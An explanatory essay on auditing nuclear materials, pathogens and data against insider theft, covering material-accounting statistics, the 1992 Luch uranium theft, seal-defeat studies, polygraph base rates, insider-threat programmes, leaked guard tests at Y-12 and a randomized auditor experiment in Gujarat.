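An audit of the inventory subtracts the amount of material found from the amount that ought to be there. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary calls the difference "material unaccounted for". If the plant holds only intact items, such as finished fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. A plant that processes plutonium as a liquid or powder hardly ever gets zero, even if nobody has stolen anything. Sometimes the difference is negative, and the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

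The auditor therefore needs to know how large an innocent difference could be. The standard error of the inventory difference, σ, combines the measurement errors in all four terms. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. An auditor who raises the alarm whenever the difference exceeds 1.645σ will then raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the periods in which nothing is missing. If someone has taken an amount L, the curve is centred on L instead, and the chance of an alarm is:

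1 − Φ(1.645 − L/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a given false-alarm rate, the probability of detecting a loss depends only on its size relative to σ.

Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the IAEA expects their measurements to have an uncertainty of 1 per cent. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and balances its accounts annually would therefore have a measurement uncertainty (σ) of 80 kg. The IAEA's benchmark for a significant loss is 8 kg, roughly what a first bomb might need.

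| Plutonium missing | Loss divided by σ | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 0.1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 1 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 1.65 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 3.29 | 95% |

An annual balance is almost useless against the theft of one bomb's worth, because the theft barely raises the chance of an alarm. The example is close to real estimates. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did a similar calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant and found that a loss would have to reach 246 kg before inspectors could detect it with 95 per cent confidence (reported in Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

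Lyman's suggestion that inspectors tolerate more false alarms to catch more diversions wouldn't help much here. Even if the auditor accepted false alarms 20 per cent of the time, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would rise only to 23 per cent, so the plant needs a smaller σ.

### How modern plants do better

One way to reduce σ is to measure more precisely. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure the material without destroying it are typically accurate to within 1 to 10 per cent, while chemical analysis of a sample can be accurate to within 0.1 to 1 per cent. But even if the example plant could close its whole annual balance to 0.1 per cent, σ would be 8 kg, and an 8 kg theft would raise the alarm only 26 per cent of the time.

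Balancing the books more often helps much more. In an average week the plant handles about 154 kg, so σ for a weekly balance would be about 1.5 kg, and a theft of 8 kg in one week would be more than five times σ. The auditor would have to raise the threshold, because 52 tests a year at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm. Even with a threshold high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5 per cent, the auditor would have about a 98 per cent chance of detecting the theft.

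This calculation is too optimistic for a real plant. A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator can't do one every week. Instead, operators use near-real-time accounting, estimating what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, and these estimates add errors of their own. A thief could also spread the 8 kg over a year, taking about 150 g a week. That is a tenth of σ, which is as hard to detect as the original theft was in the annual balance. Adding up the weekly differences helps if their errors are independent, but a miscalibrated instrument produces the same error every week.

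Modern plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and radiation monitors at the exits. It isn't clear how well the combination works. In 2005, Lyman described Rokkasho's system as the state of the art, but had seen no report claiming that it could meet the IAEA's detection goals. Plants may have improved since then, though the IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives 1 per cent as the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing.

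### When the books don't balance

Even if the alarm sounds, the plant has to find out whether anything was stolen, and there are usually several innocent explanations.

At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks. By 1994 the inventory difference had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator had an instrument for measuring the stuck powder, but its uncertainty was about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg, so the measurements couldn't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the powder. The operator refused until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the difference was below 10 kg. There was apparently no theft, but one could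 have gone undetected for years.

An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, gives a better idea of how quickly accounting can detect a real loss. A pipe broke and leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Accounting revealed the problem first, when the plant's safeguards staff found that the amount of material received didn't match the amount shipped. Several of the safety instruments were faulty. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accounting at the plant as "fully operational".

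These systems exist mainly to catch governments, but Lyman says better national accounting would also help operators detect theft by their own staff. It might also deter some thieves, and *Basic Concepts of Materials Accounting*, a Los Alamos course text by Markin, lists deterrence as one of accounting's purposes. But an insider who knows how large a difference the plant tolerates also knows how much he can take undetected.

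### The theft at Luch, 1992

Leonid Smirnov knew this about Luch, a state nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. He was an engineer who had worked there for more than 25 years, and his job was to weigh highly enriched uranium, issue it to research teams and keep records of it.

In 1992 prices in Russia were rising much faster than Smirnov's salary. He read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 g of uranium elsewhere, and decided to do the same. He hoped to make at most $500, about two years' pay, and wanted a new refrigerator and a gas stove. In Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 television interview whose title gives the wrong first name, he said that he had never before taken so much as a bolt from the plant.

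From May to September, Smirnov took uranium enriched to 90 per cent, one or two small vials at a time, while his colleagues were out smoking. Hobbs and Moran estimate that he did this 25 to 30 times. The laboratory had no cameras and apparently no two-person rule. The gate had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched bags there. Smirnov kept the powder in a jar on his balcony until he had 1,538 g, more than he had planned.

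The theft didn't show up in the accounts because Luch expected to lose some uranium. Some always spills or washes away during processing, and the institute allowed about 3 per cent for this "irretrievable loss". Smirnov worked neatly enough to lose less, and told Frontline that he could then take about 1 per cent a month. The total missing, including what he stole, stayed within the allowance.

If the thief's figure of 1 per cent is right, about 44 kg of uranium a month was passing through his hands, and he could write off about 1.3 kg of it without explanation. Roughly five weeks' allowance would have covered the entire theft. This estimate is rough because it depends on his recollection. In PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, he said that 3 per cent "could be easily taken without any notice".

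In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Camp calls the 3 per cent limit unusually high and suggests that sites set limits low enough to reveal much smaller losses. A lower limit would have slowed the theft, but Smirnov could still have stayed under it by taking less each time. The more basic mistake was to let one person handle the uranium, weigh it and keep the account. An auditor who compared Smirnov's entries with the limit would have found nothing wrong.

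She could have learned more by reweighing some of the material herself, or by checking whether the "lost" uranium was in the waste. The waste would have been hard to measure. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 25 per cent when balancing the accounts of a waste store, so one month's check might not have settled anything. But it would at least have been a way to check on Smirnov without relying on him. It isn't known whether anybody outside his laboratory had audited its accounts.

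The police caught Smirnov by accident. He packed the uranium into a travelling bag and went to Podolsk station, planning to leave it in a luggage locker in Moscow while he looked for a buyer. On the platform he met some drunk neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from their factory. Officers stopped the whole group and noticed the lead-wrapped containers in Smirnov's bag. He told them what was inside so that they wouldn't open it. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* instead attributes the arrest to a suspicion that Smirnov himself had stolen equipment from Luch. The police were not looking for uranium in either account. Smirnov received three years' probation.

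Luch wasn't the only Russian site with this weakness. A Russian account published on the PBS website mentions about ten criminal cases of nuclear theft in four years, and says that thieves got around a "kilogram unit of measure", presumably meaning that the inventory records ignored smaller quantities.

### Counting vials

Accounting is much simpler if the site stores separate items. A laboratory with 10,000 numbered vials has no measurement error, because each vial is either in the freezer or not. But counting all of them takes time, and, as noted earlier, US pathogen laboratories have to do a complete count only on certain occasions. An auditor will usually check a sample.

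Suppose the records list N vials, D of them are missing, and the auditor looks for n vials chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n vials out of N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no missing vials.

If five of 10,000 vials are missing and an auditor checks 200, the chance of finding a gap is about 10 per cent. The auditor would have to check about 4,500 vials, nearly half the collection, to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If 500 vials were missing, checking 200 would almost certainly reveal a gap. A small sample is therefore a good way to test whether a laboratory keeps its records properly, but it will probably miss the theft of a few vials. The same formula applies to any list, including a list of access rights at an AI company.

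The sample also has to be random. If the auditor always starts with the freezer nearest the door, a technician will soon learn to steal from another one. And finding a vial doesn't prove that its contents match the label, because it could be a dummy left by a thief. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by checking some items more thoroughly than others. They count the items to find any missing, weigh some or measure their radiation to see if a large part has gone, and send samples from a few for chemical analysis, which can reveal smaller losses. The more thorough checks cost more, so inspectors can do fewer of them.

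### Can the auditor trust the seals?

Inspectors put tamper-indicating seals on containers they have already measured. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can count the container without measuring its contents again, which saves a great deal of work. But if someone has removed material without visibly disturbing the seal, the count will miss the loss.

Johnston, who worked on a Los Alamos team that tries to defeat security devices, concluded in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001) that most seals then in use were highly vulnerable to simple, quick attacks. According to Bunn and Sagan, the study covered 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use, including some sophisticated fibre-optic seals, and all 120 could be defeated without the usual inspections revealing it.

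*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported that the team then examined 198 more seals and defeated every one. Price was a poor guide to quality, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones. Small changes to a seal, or to how people used it, would often have made it much more effective, but users almost never made them.

The team were specialists, and an ordinary technician might not do as well. But they used only simple methods, and an insider may have months to practise. The results are more than 20 years old, and newer seals may be better. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes containers from Sandia National Laboratories that turn brown if someone tampers with them. An auditor who depends on such a device should still ask whether anyone has tried to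 defeat it.

The Los Alamos team also proposed a seal that holds secret information and erases it as soon as someone opens the seal (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005, *Nuclear safeguards and security*). An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. With the proposed seal, a thief can't restore the erased information because he never knew it. In one prototype, built from less than $8 of parts, opening the container makes the seal display the time and a matching code. The inspector doesn't know the right code in advance and has to report it to headquarters. That would be useful in an audit, since nobody could complete the inspection form without looking at the seal.

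### Microbes and data

Weighing and counting can reveal a theft of plutonium because a thief can't take any without leaving less behind. These checks don't work for microbes, because a thief needs only a trace to grow a new culture. With enough nutrients, a single bacterium that divides every hour will have about 17 million descendants a day later. Laboratories also grow and destroy cultures as part of their normal work, so an auditor has no fixed total to check against the books.

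A count can reveal a missing vial or careless records, but counting the flasks at Fort Detrick would presumably not have shown that someone had taken anthrax spores from one of them.

An inventory count is even less likely to reveal a theft of data, because an auditor can find every file present and unaltered even after a thief has copied them. A. Q. Khan didn't need to remove any drawings from Almelo if he could copy what they showed. The same applies to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

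Auditors of microbes and data therefore have to examine access and movement. Johnston, Warner and colleagues draw a related distinction between inventory, which means counting and locating assets, and security, which has to deal with people who are trying to cheat. They found that sites often start using a device for inventory and gradually come to treat it as security. A radio tag, for example, can help a laboratory find a vial, but the team showed that tags are easy to counterfeit or move to another object.

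For a dangerous microbe, the auditor can ask who has been alone with the culture, compare the door records with the work planned for that day, and watch whether staff really work in pairs. Checking what leaves the building is harder. A monitor at the exit may detect plutonium by its radiation, but even this is unreliable. Bunn and Sagan describe a security expert who carried a manufacturer's own test sample through its monitor undetected three times out of five. No comparable monitor could find a trace of bacteria in someone's pocket, so security depends mostly on the controls inside the laboratory.

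When the inventory is data, an auditor can find out which accounts can read a file, which have read it, and how much information has left the network. She can also ask an authorised user to try to send out a dummy file. Software can search every entry in a log, so she doesn't need to rely on a sample of 200, as she might with freezers. But she has to know what a suspicious entry would look like, and an insider who copies a file he uses every day may not produce one. She also needs to check who can edit the log. If the administrator she is checking can delete entries, the log may look normal after a theft, as Smirnov's accounts did.

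## Can an audit show that staff screening works?

An inventory can't reveal the theft of a microbe or a file, so a site that holds either depends heavily on giving access only to people it can trust. An auditor can establish whether the site screened everyone it was supposed to screen, but usually can't establish whether the screening identifies the most serious insiders, because there are so few of them.

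An auditor can easily check whether everyone with access has been screened by comparing every name on the list of working badges with the personnel files. This could reveal, for example, a contractor whose criminal-record check never came back.

To find out whether screening works, an auditor would need to know how many serious offences it prevented. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 staff, one in 1,000 of whom would commit such an offence over ten years without screening, and screening stops half of these offences. The laboratory should then expect one offence in the decade instead of two. If offences are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of having no offences with screening and a 14 per cent chance without it. Ten years without an offence would therefore be weak evidence that screening works, even if the laboratory could be sure it hadn't missed one.

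### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, shows how poorly screening can work when dangerous people are rare. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses the recordings to infer whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for screening staff this way, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

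The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. With that index, a randomly chosen spy would score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 per cent of the time. The Council thought real polygraph screening was less accurate. The agency also has to choose a threshold for how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

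| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the sensitive threshold, the test catches eight of the ten spies, but 1,606 people fail and only 0.5 per cent of them are spies. The general formula is:

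share of failures who are spies = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here, s is the proportion of spies who fail (0.8), f is the proportion of loyal employees who fail (0.16), and b is the base rate, the proportion of spies among everyone tested (0.001). Loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct detections. If half of the 10,000 people tested were guilty, as might happen among criminal suspects, 83 per cent of those who failed the same test would be guilty. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the ratio of false alarms to correct detections far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it does.

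With a higher threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. Passing also lowers the chance that a given employee is a spy only slightly, from one in 1,000 to one in 1,245. Yet the Council encountered a widespread belief among security officials that passing "cleared" a person.

Either version of the programme could pass a compliance check if the agency tested everyone and investigated every failure. The strict version would look better on paper, with only 41 cases to investigate and the right result for 99.5 per cent of staff. That accuracy doesn't show that the test catches spies, because a test that passed everyone would be right for 99.9 per cent. The auditor would need to know what proportion of spies fail, and she can't learn this from the agency's records, which list a spy who passes as a loyal employee.

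Research doesn't fill the gap, because all 57 studies that the Council used to estimate the polygraph's accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four of them simulated screening. The Council noted that its arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, so replacing the polygraph with software wouldn't solve the problem unless the software were much more accurate. The software's accuracy would also be hard to establish. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, point out that there are too few known insider cases at nuclear sites to test AI detection tools properly, so evaluators have to use substitute measures, and good results on these may not carry over to real insiders.

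### People change after they are hired

Even a perfect check at hiring would miss people who become dangerous later. Of more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage-related offences since the Second World War, all but one seem to have joined the government without intending to spy. Bunn and Sagan report that many thieves at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry also showed no sign of being untrustworthy until long after they were hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked at Luch for more than 25 years when he stole uranium from the site.

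The site therefore depends on colleagues to notice a change and report it. They may stay silent because they fear retaliation, don't want to get a friend fired, or assume that somebody else has already reported it.

Managers also have reasons not to act on warning signs. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, after telling colleagues and superiors for years that suicide bombing was justified. According to Bunn and Sagan, removing an officer was slow and difficult, the Army wanted to keep its psychiatrists, and some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his political views would look discriminatory. Hasan was also about to transfer to another base, so his superiors would no longer have to deal with him.

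Every formal evaluation he received was positive, so an auditor who read them would have found an officer in good standing. The more detailed personal files stayed at each base, and the Army destroyed them when an officer moved on.

### Sharif Mobley

Sharif Mobley worked as a labourer at American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. Bunn and Sagan list five plants, while the NRC Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* gives six, probably because Salem and Hope Creek in New Jersey share a site. He hauled materials and set up scaffolding for contractors, according to AP's *Al-Qaida suspect from NJ worked at 6 nuke plants* (2010). He could move around the plants without an escort, except in the vital areas.

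In March 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him on suspicion of involvement with al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape. It then emerged that he had called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told fellow union members that "if a holy war comes, look out". The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues, but apparently none of the union members did.

Mobley passed background checks as late as 2008, two years after his alleged radicalisation, according to Electricity Forum's *Beef up nuclear employee screening*. He worked mainly during refuelling shutdowns, for several weeks at a time, so his supervisors had little chance to see him change. An NRC inspector who checked Mobley's file might well have found every check complete. She would have had to talk to the coworkers who put up scaffolding with him to learn about his remarks.

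When Mobley was arrested, nobody had linked him to any wrongdoing at the plants. The case is good evidence that the reporting system failed, but it doesn't show that a report would have prevented an attack.

### Did the warning signs identify the saboteurs?

Bunn and Sagan cite a finding that 97 per cent of computer saboteurs had worried people at work beforehand. The figure comes from *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008), which examined 30 cases in which insiders sabotaged computer systems or used them to harm someone. The worrying behaviour included violence and drug use, but also lateness, mood swings and poor hygiene.

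The 30 cases came from a larger set of 49, and the researchers chose them because their files held enough information. Fuller files are probably also more likely to mention odd behaviour. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) had already reported on all 49 in *Insider Threat Study*. They found that 80 per cent of the insiders had drawn concern from someone, and that in 97 per cent of those cases someone at work was concerned. That is about 78 per cent of all the insiders, still a large majority, but more than a fifth of the saboteurs gave their workplace no warning that the researchers could find.

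A bigger problem is that neither study counted the harmless employees who behaved the same way. Suppose 20 per cent of loyal staff are sometimes late, moody or quarrelsome enough to worry a supervisor. If ten of 10,000 employees were future saboteurs, supervisors would notice nearly all ten, along with about 2,000 people who would never sabotage anything. Only 0.5 per cent of those noticed would be saboteurs, the same as for the sensitive polygraph. If only 5 per cent of loyal staff behaved this way, the figure would be about 2 per cent. Nobody knows the true proportion of loyal staff who do, and it would vary with how broadly supervisors interpreted "worrying". Moore and colleagues warn against generalising from their cases.

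Some signs are probably much better than others at separating dangerous employees from harmless ones. In 31 per cent of the 49 cases, someone else had information about the insider's plans, intentions or activities, and in 20 per cent the insider had made a direct threat. Few harmless employees plan or threaten sabotage, so a report of either deserves far more attention than a report of lateness.

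Moore and colleagues say that organisations ignored the signs, but in the larger study by Keeney and colleagues, insiders faced consequences in 74 per cent of the cases where their behaviour had drawn concern. Punishment could make things worse, because dismissals, disputes and demotions were among the most common triggers for an attack. An employer who acts on a warning sign should therefore also limit what the person can do to its systems.

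At the time of the attack, 59 per cent of the saboteurs no longer worked for the organisation. In 26 per cent of all cases, a former employee could attack because the organisation had not disabled their access. An auditor can find this weakness by comparing a list of people who have left with a list of active accounts, without judging anyone's character.

### The Energy Department's insider threat programme

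The Department of Energy has more than 13,000 federal employees and over 120,000 contractor employees. In 2014 it set up an insider threat programme to combine information about them from its security, personnel and counterintelligence offices. This programme is separate from the human reliability programme for weapons workers.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), after more than eight years the department still hadn't fully met seven of the 26 minimum standards for such programmes in the federal government. It lacked:

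- a requirement for yearly insider threat training for everyone with a security clearance;
- a reliable way to verify that they had completed the training, since many contractors kept their own records;
- a formal arrangement for independent reviews of the programme;
- monitoring of users on all classified networks;
- procedures for the programme's staff to obtain sensitive information, such as law enforcement records;
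- formal training for those staff in privacy and civil liberties law;
- an annual report, which the programme hadn't produced since the one for 2017.

The gap in network monitoring is probably the most serious, because an employee who copies files on an unmonitored network may go unnoticed. The department hadn't identified how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so it couldn't work out how large the gap was. The missing training matters too, because screening for disloyalty won't prevent mistakes. The department reported about 250 insider incidents for 2017, and most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system.

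Auditors had found many of these problems long before. Since 2015, four independent reviewers had given the department about 50 findings and recommendations, but it hadn't formally tracked them. Carnegie Mellon University recommended in 2015 that the department verify who had completed the training, and a federal task force found in 2022 that it still wasn't doing so. The department had also paid a NASA unit for technical help, but NASA stopped its review in October 2021 because the department had made so little progress on NASA's recommendations.

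GAO added seven recommendations of its own and had closed five by May 2026. The department had resumed its annual reports, and in December 2024 it issued a revised order that put the programme's analysis centre under a single senior official and spelled out the contractors' duties. The other two recommendations were partly addressed. The department still needed a working system to track all its reviewers' findings and an assessment of the money, people and technology the programme needs.

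GAO closed four of the five recommendations based on the revised order, but closing them doesn't show that the department meets all seven standards. GAO hasn't published a new assessment of each standard. In March 2026 it was still waiting to see what extra resources would help the programme reach the minimum, so the department probably hadn't met all seven.

### The case for screening

Sites still have reason to screen staff, because a simple rule can exclude some dangerous people. The Army's clearance standard, for example, should have excluded Bruce Ivins. But such rules miss others. Only 30 per cent of the 49 computer saboteurs had an arrest record, so a check of arrests would have missed the rest.

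The National Research Council points out that wrongly rejecting an applicant also usually does less harm than wrongly suspecting a trained scientist, although this is less true for jobs that few people can do. An employer can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence against applicants than against existing staff.

Screening may also deter people. The Council thought polygraph tests probably discourage some violations and prompt some confessions, but it found surprisingly little research on deterrence. The effect depends on what people believe about the test, so an auditor who reports that the polygraph catches few spies could make it less of a deterrent. Concealing the finding would be worse, because managers who overestimate the test may relax their other controls. Congress told the Energy Department to revise its polygraph programme in light of the Council's report. The Congressional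 Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and ending polygraph screening among the possible options.

The case for continuous checks is stronger than the case for periodic ones. The US government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances every five years, with little checking in between. Some convicted spies said they had treated the interval as an opportunity, and some planned to leave before the next investigation. An automatic alert about an arrest or a large unexplained debt would shorten that interval to days or weeks.

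More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a monthly check wrongly flags 1 per cent of loyal staff, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 11 per cent of them at least once in a year. The site then needs a second, more accurate step to distinguish them from real threats. Suppose investigators could clear 99 per cent of the 1,598 loyal employees who failed the sensitive polygraph, without clearing any of the eight spies. Sixteen loyal employees would remain, so a third of the remaining suspects would be spies. Doctors often follow a cheap test with a better one, but the Council found no comparable follow-up test for the polygraph. It advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against the employee.

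An auditor can at least test whether the alerts lead to action. She can take the last 20 arrests of badge holders, measure how long news of each took to reach the manager who controls access, and ask what the manager did next.

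## Why do facilities pass audits they should fail?

Somebody has to check an auditor's work to show that an audit was too lenient, and this rarely happens. The best evidence comes from a few cases where somebody did. Investigators at an American weapons plant worked out why its guards had done so well in a mock attack, and economists in India re-measured the pollution from factories that had just been audited. Both groups found that some of the good results could not be trusted.

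### Guards who had seen the test

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards fought off four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, so the site's federal manager became suspicious and asked the Energy Department's inspector general to investigate.

Two of the guards in the test had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Both denied that this had affected what they did. The inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

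Investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described leaks going back to the mid-1980s, in which managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, what the target was, and whether to expect a diversion. The guards reportedly learned such details about three weeks before one exercise, in late 2000 or early 2001, and made a special plan. Witnesses also described guards following the attackers on their tour of the plant, parking trucks where they would make good barricades, and putting tape or mud over the laser sensors that register a hit.

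The evidence for these older leaks is weaker than for the 2003 one. It is testimony, and investigators found no documents to support or refute it. Witnesses named two employees of Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards. Both denied leaking anything. They said a guard might mistake ordinary training for a tip-off, because Wackenhut trained guards to defend the plant's most vulnerable places, which the tests also targeted. The inspector general still found the witnesses credible. A Wackenhut official had also admitted that extra guards had stood by to join past tests.

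Bunn and Sagan present the leaks as established fact and attribute many years of cheating to Wackenhut, which took over only in January 2000. They also say the force received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in exercises up to 2003. They cite the inspector general's report for this, but its findings don't include those figures. The report does confirm that Wackenhut's fee depended on an evaluation of its performance, so the company had a financial reason to do well.

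Leaks like these matter for insider risk because guards are insiders too. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

Wackenhut's staff had helped plan the tests they took part in. The inspector general recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement and add safeguards against leaks. The NRC's recent changes to mock attacks at commercial reactors go in the opposite direction.

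Wackenhut said it had already introduced a simpler fix for the standby guards, recording where every guard was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. The site manager's suspicion suggests that sites could also predict the result before each test, so that an unexpectedly good performance would be a reason to investigate.

Bunn and Sagan warn that a fully realistic test could put the testers at risk. This is less of a problem for the small tests most relevant to insiders. For example, if a colleague is going to try to carry a dummy container out of the building, only two or three people need to know beforehand.

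### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

An auditor who fails a client may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

From 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant, would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

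The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two regions of the state. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
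- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers re-measured pollution at a sample of plants from both groups.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
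| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when re-measured | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. If all the false readings were in the plants' favour, about one in three passes was false under the old system and about one in twelve under the new one.

The old auditors also took care to cheat in a way that would attract little attention. For soot and dust, they reported 73 per cent of readings as just below the legal limit. Only 19 per cent of the re-measured readings were in that range, and 59 per cent were over the limit.

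Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to clean up even if its auditor told the truth.

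In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the whole state.

Security audits have the same conflict of interest. In every market for third-party audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited organisation hires the auditor directly, and the AI companies that have promised external audits will do the same. But the remedy would be harder to apply to security, for several reasons.

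Repeat checks would work best on plain facts, such as whether former employees' accounts are still active. An engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney again ten days later, but two honest security auditors may disagree about whether a laboratory screens its staff well enough.

The experiment also dealt with auditors who could find the truth but didn't report it. The changes it tested wouldn't have helped an honest auditor at Doel whose terms of reference excluded the turbine hall.

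Gujarat's regulator could punish plants by cutting off their water or electricity, and it had done so at least once to about 10 per cent of them in the year before the study. Truthful reports might change much less at a chemical plant in the United States, where there is no longer a regulator to act on them.

Random assignment could also be awkward if few auditors hold the necessary clearances, or if a new auditor needs months to understand the site. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time. They introduced the parts of their package together, so they can't say which had the largest effect. But auditors reported much higher pollution once the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably contributed.

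### Checking that the equipment is there

The Russian institute that switched off its American radiation monitor every Thursday would have passed an audit that checked only whether it had one. Bunn and Sagan describe another Russian site where American government auditors photographed a security door that staff had propped wide open. The staff knew the auditors were coming and left it open anyway, presumably because they saw nothing wrong with it. These auditors noticed the problem, but an auditor who checked only whether the door had a lock could have passed it.

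Y-12 had a more serious version of this problem. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences around the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium. They hammered on the building's wall and poured blood on it before a guard confronted them. The protesters were outsiders, but the weaknesses they exposed could also have helped an insider.

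A fixed camera covering the place where protesters got in had been out of service for about six months, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012). Staff tested the security equipment periodically but checked only that each device was sending a signal. One device had lost a feature that would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. Neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long it had been broken.

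The alarms went off, but Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another had the protesters on his camera and didn't notice them. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a federal assessment concluded that Y-12's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The assessment covered only the alarms, and it was correct about them. A better test would have been to trip a sensor at four in the morning and time how long a guard took to arrive and look around. Talking to the guards would also have helped. They told investigators that they often found out a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

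Training records can mislead an auditor in the same way. In 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that some guards at Oak Ridge had signed attendance sheets for refresher training they never received. The inspectors could discover this only by checking evidence other than the signatures.

### Scores that decide careers

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on a monthly test of launch procedures. Investigators found the answers on officers' phones while looking into illegal drug use. By the end of the month the Air Force had suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews.

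Few of the launch officers seem to have needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90 per cent, and when the Air Force retested them, more than nine in ten passed. But commanders had used the scores to help decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100 per cent. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, blamed a demand for perfection that had created stress and fear.

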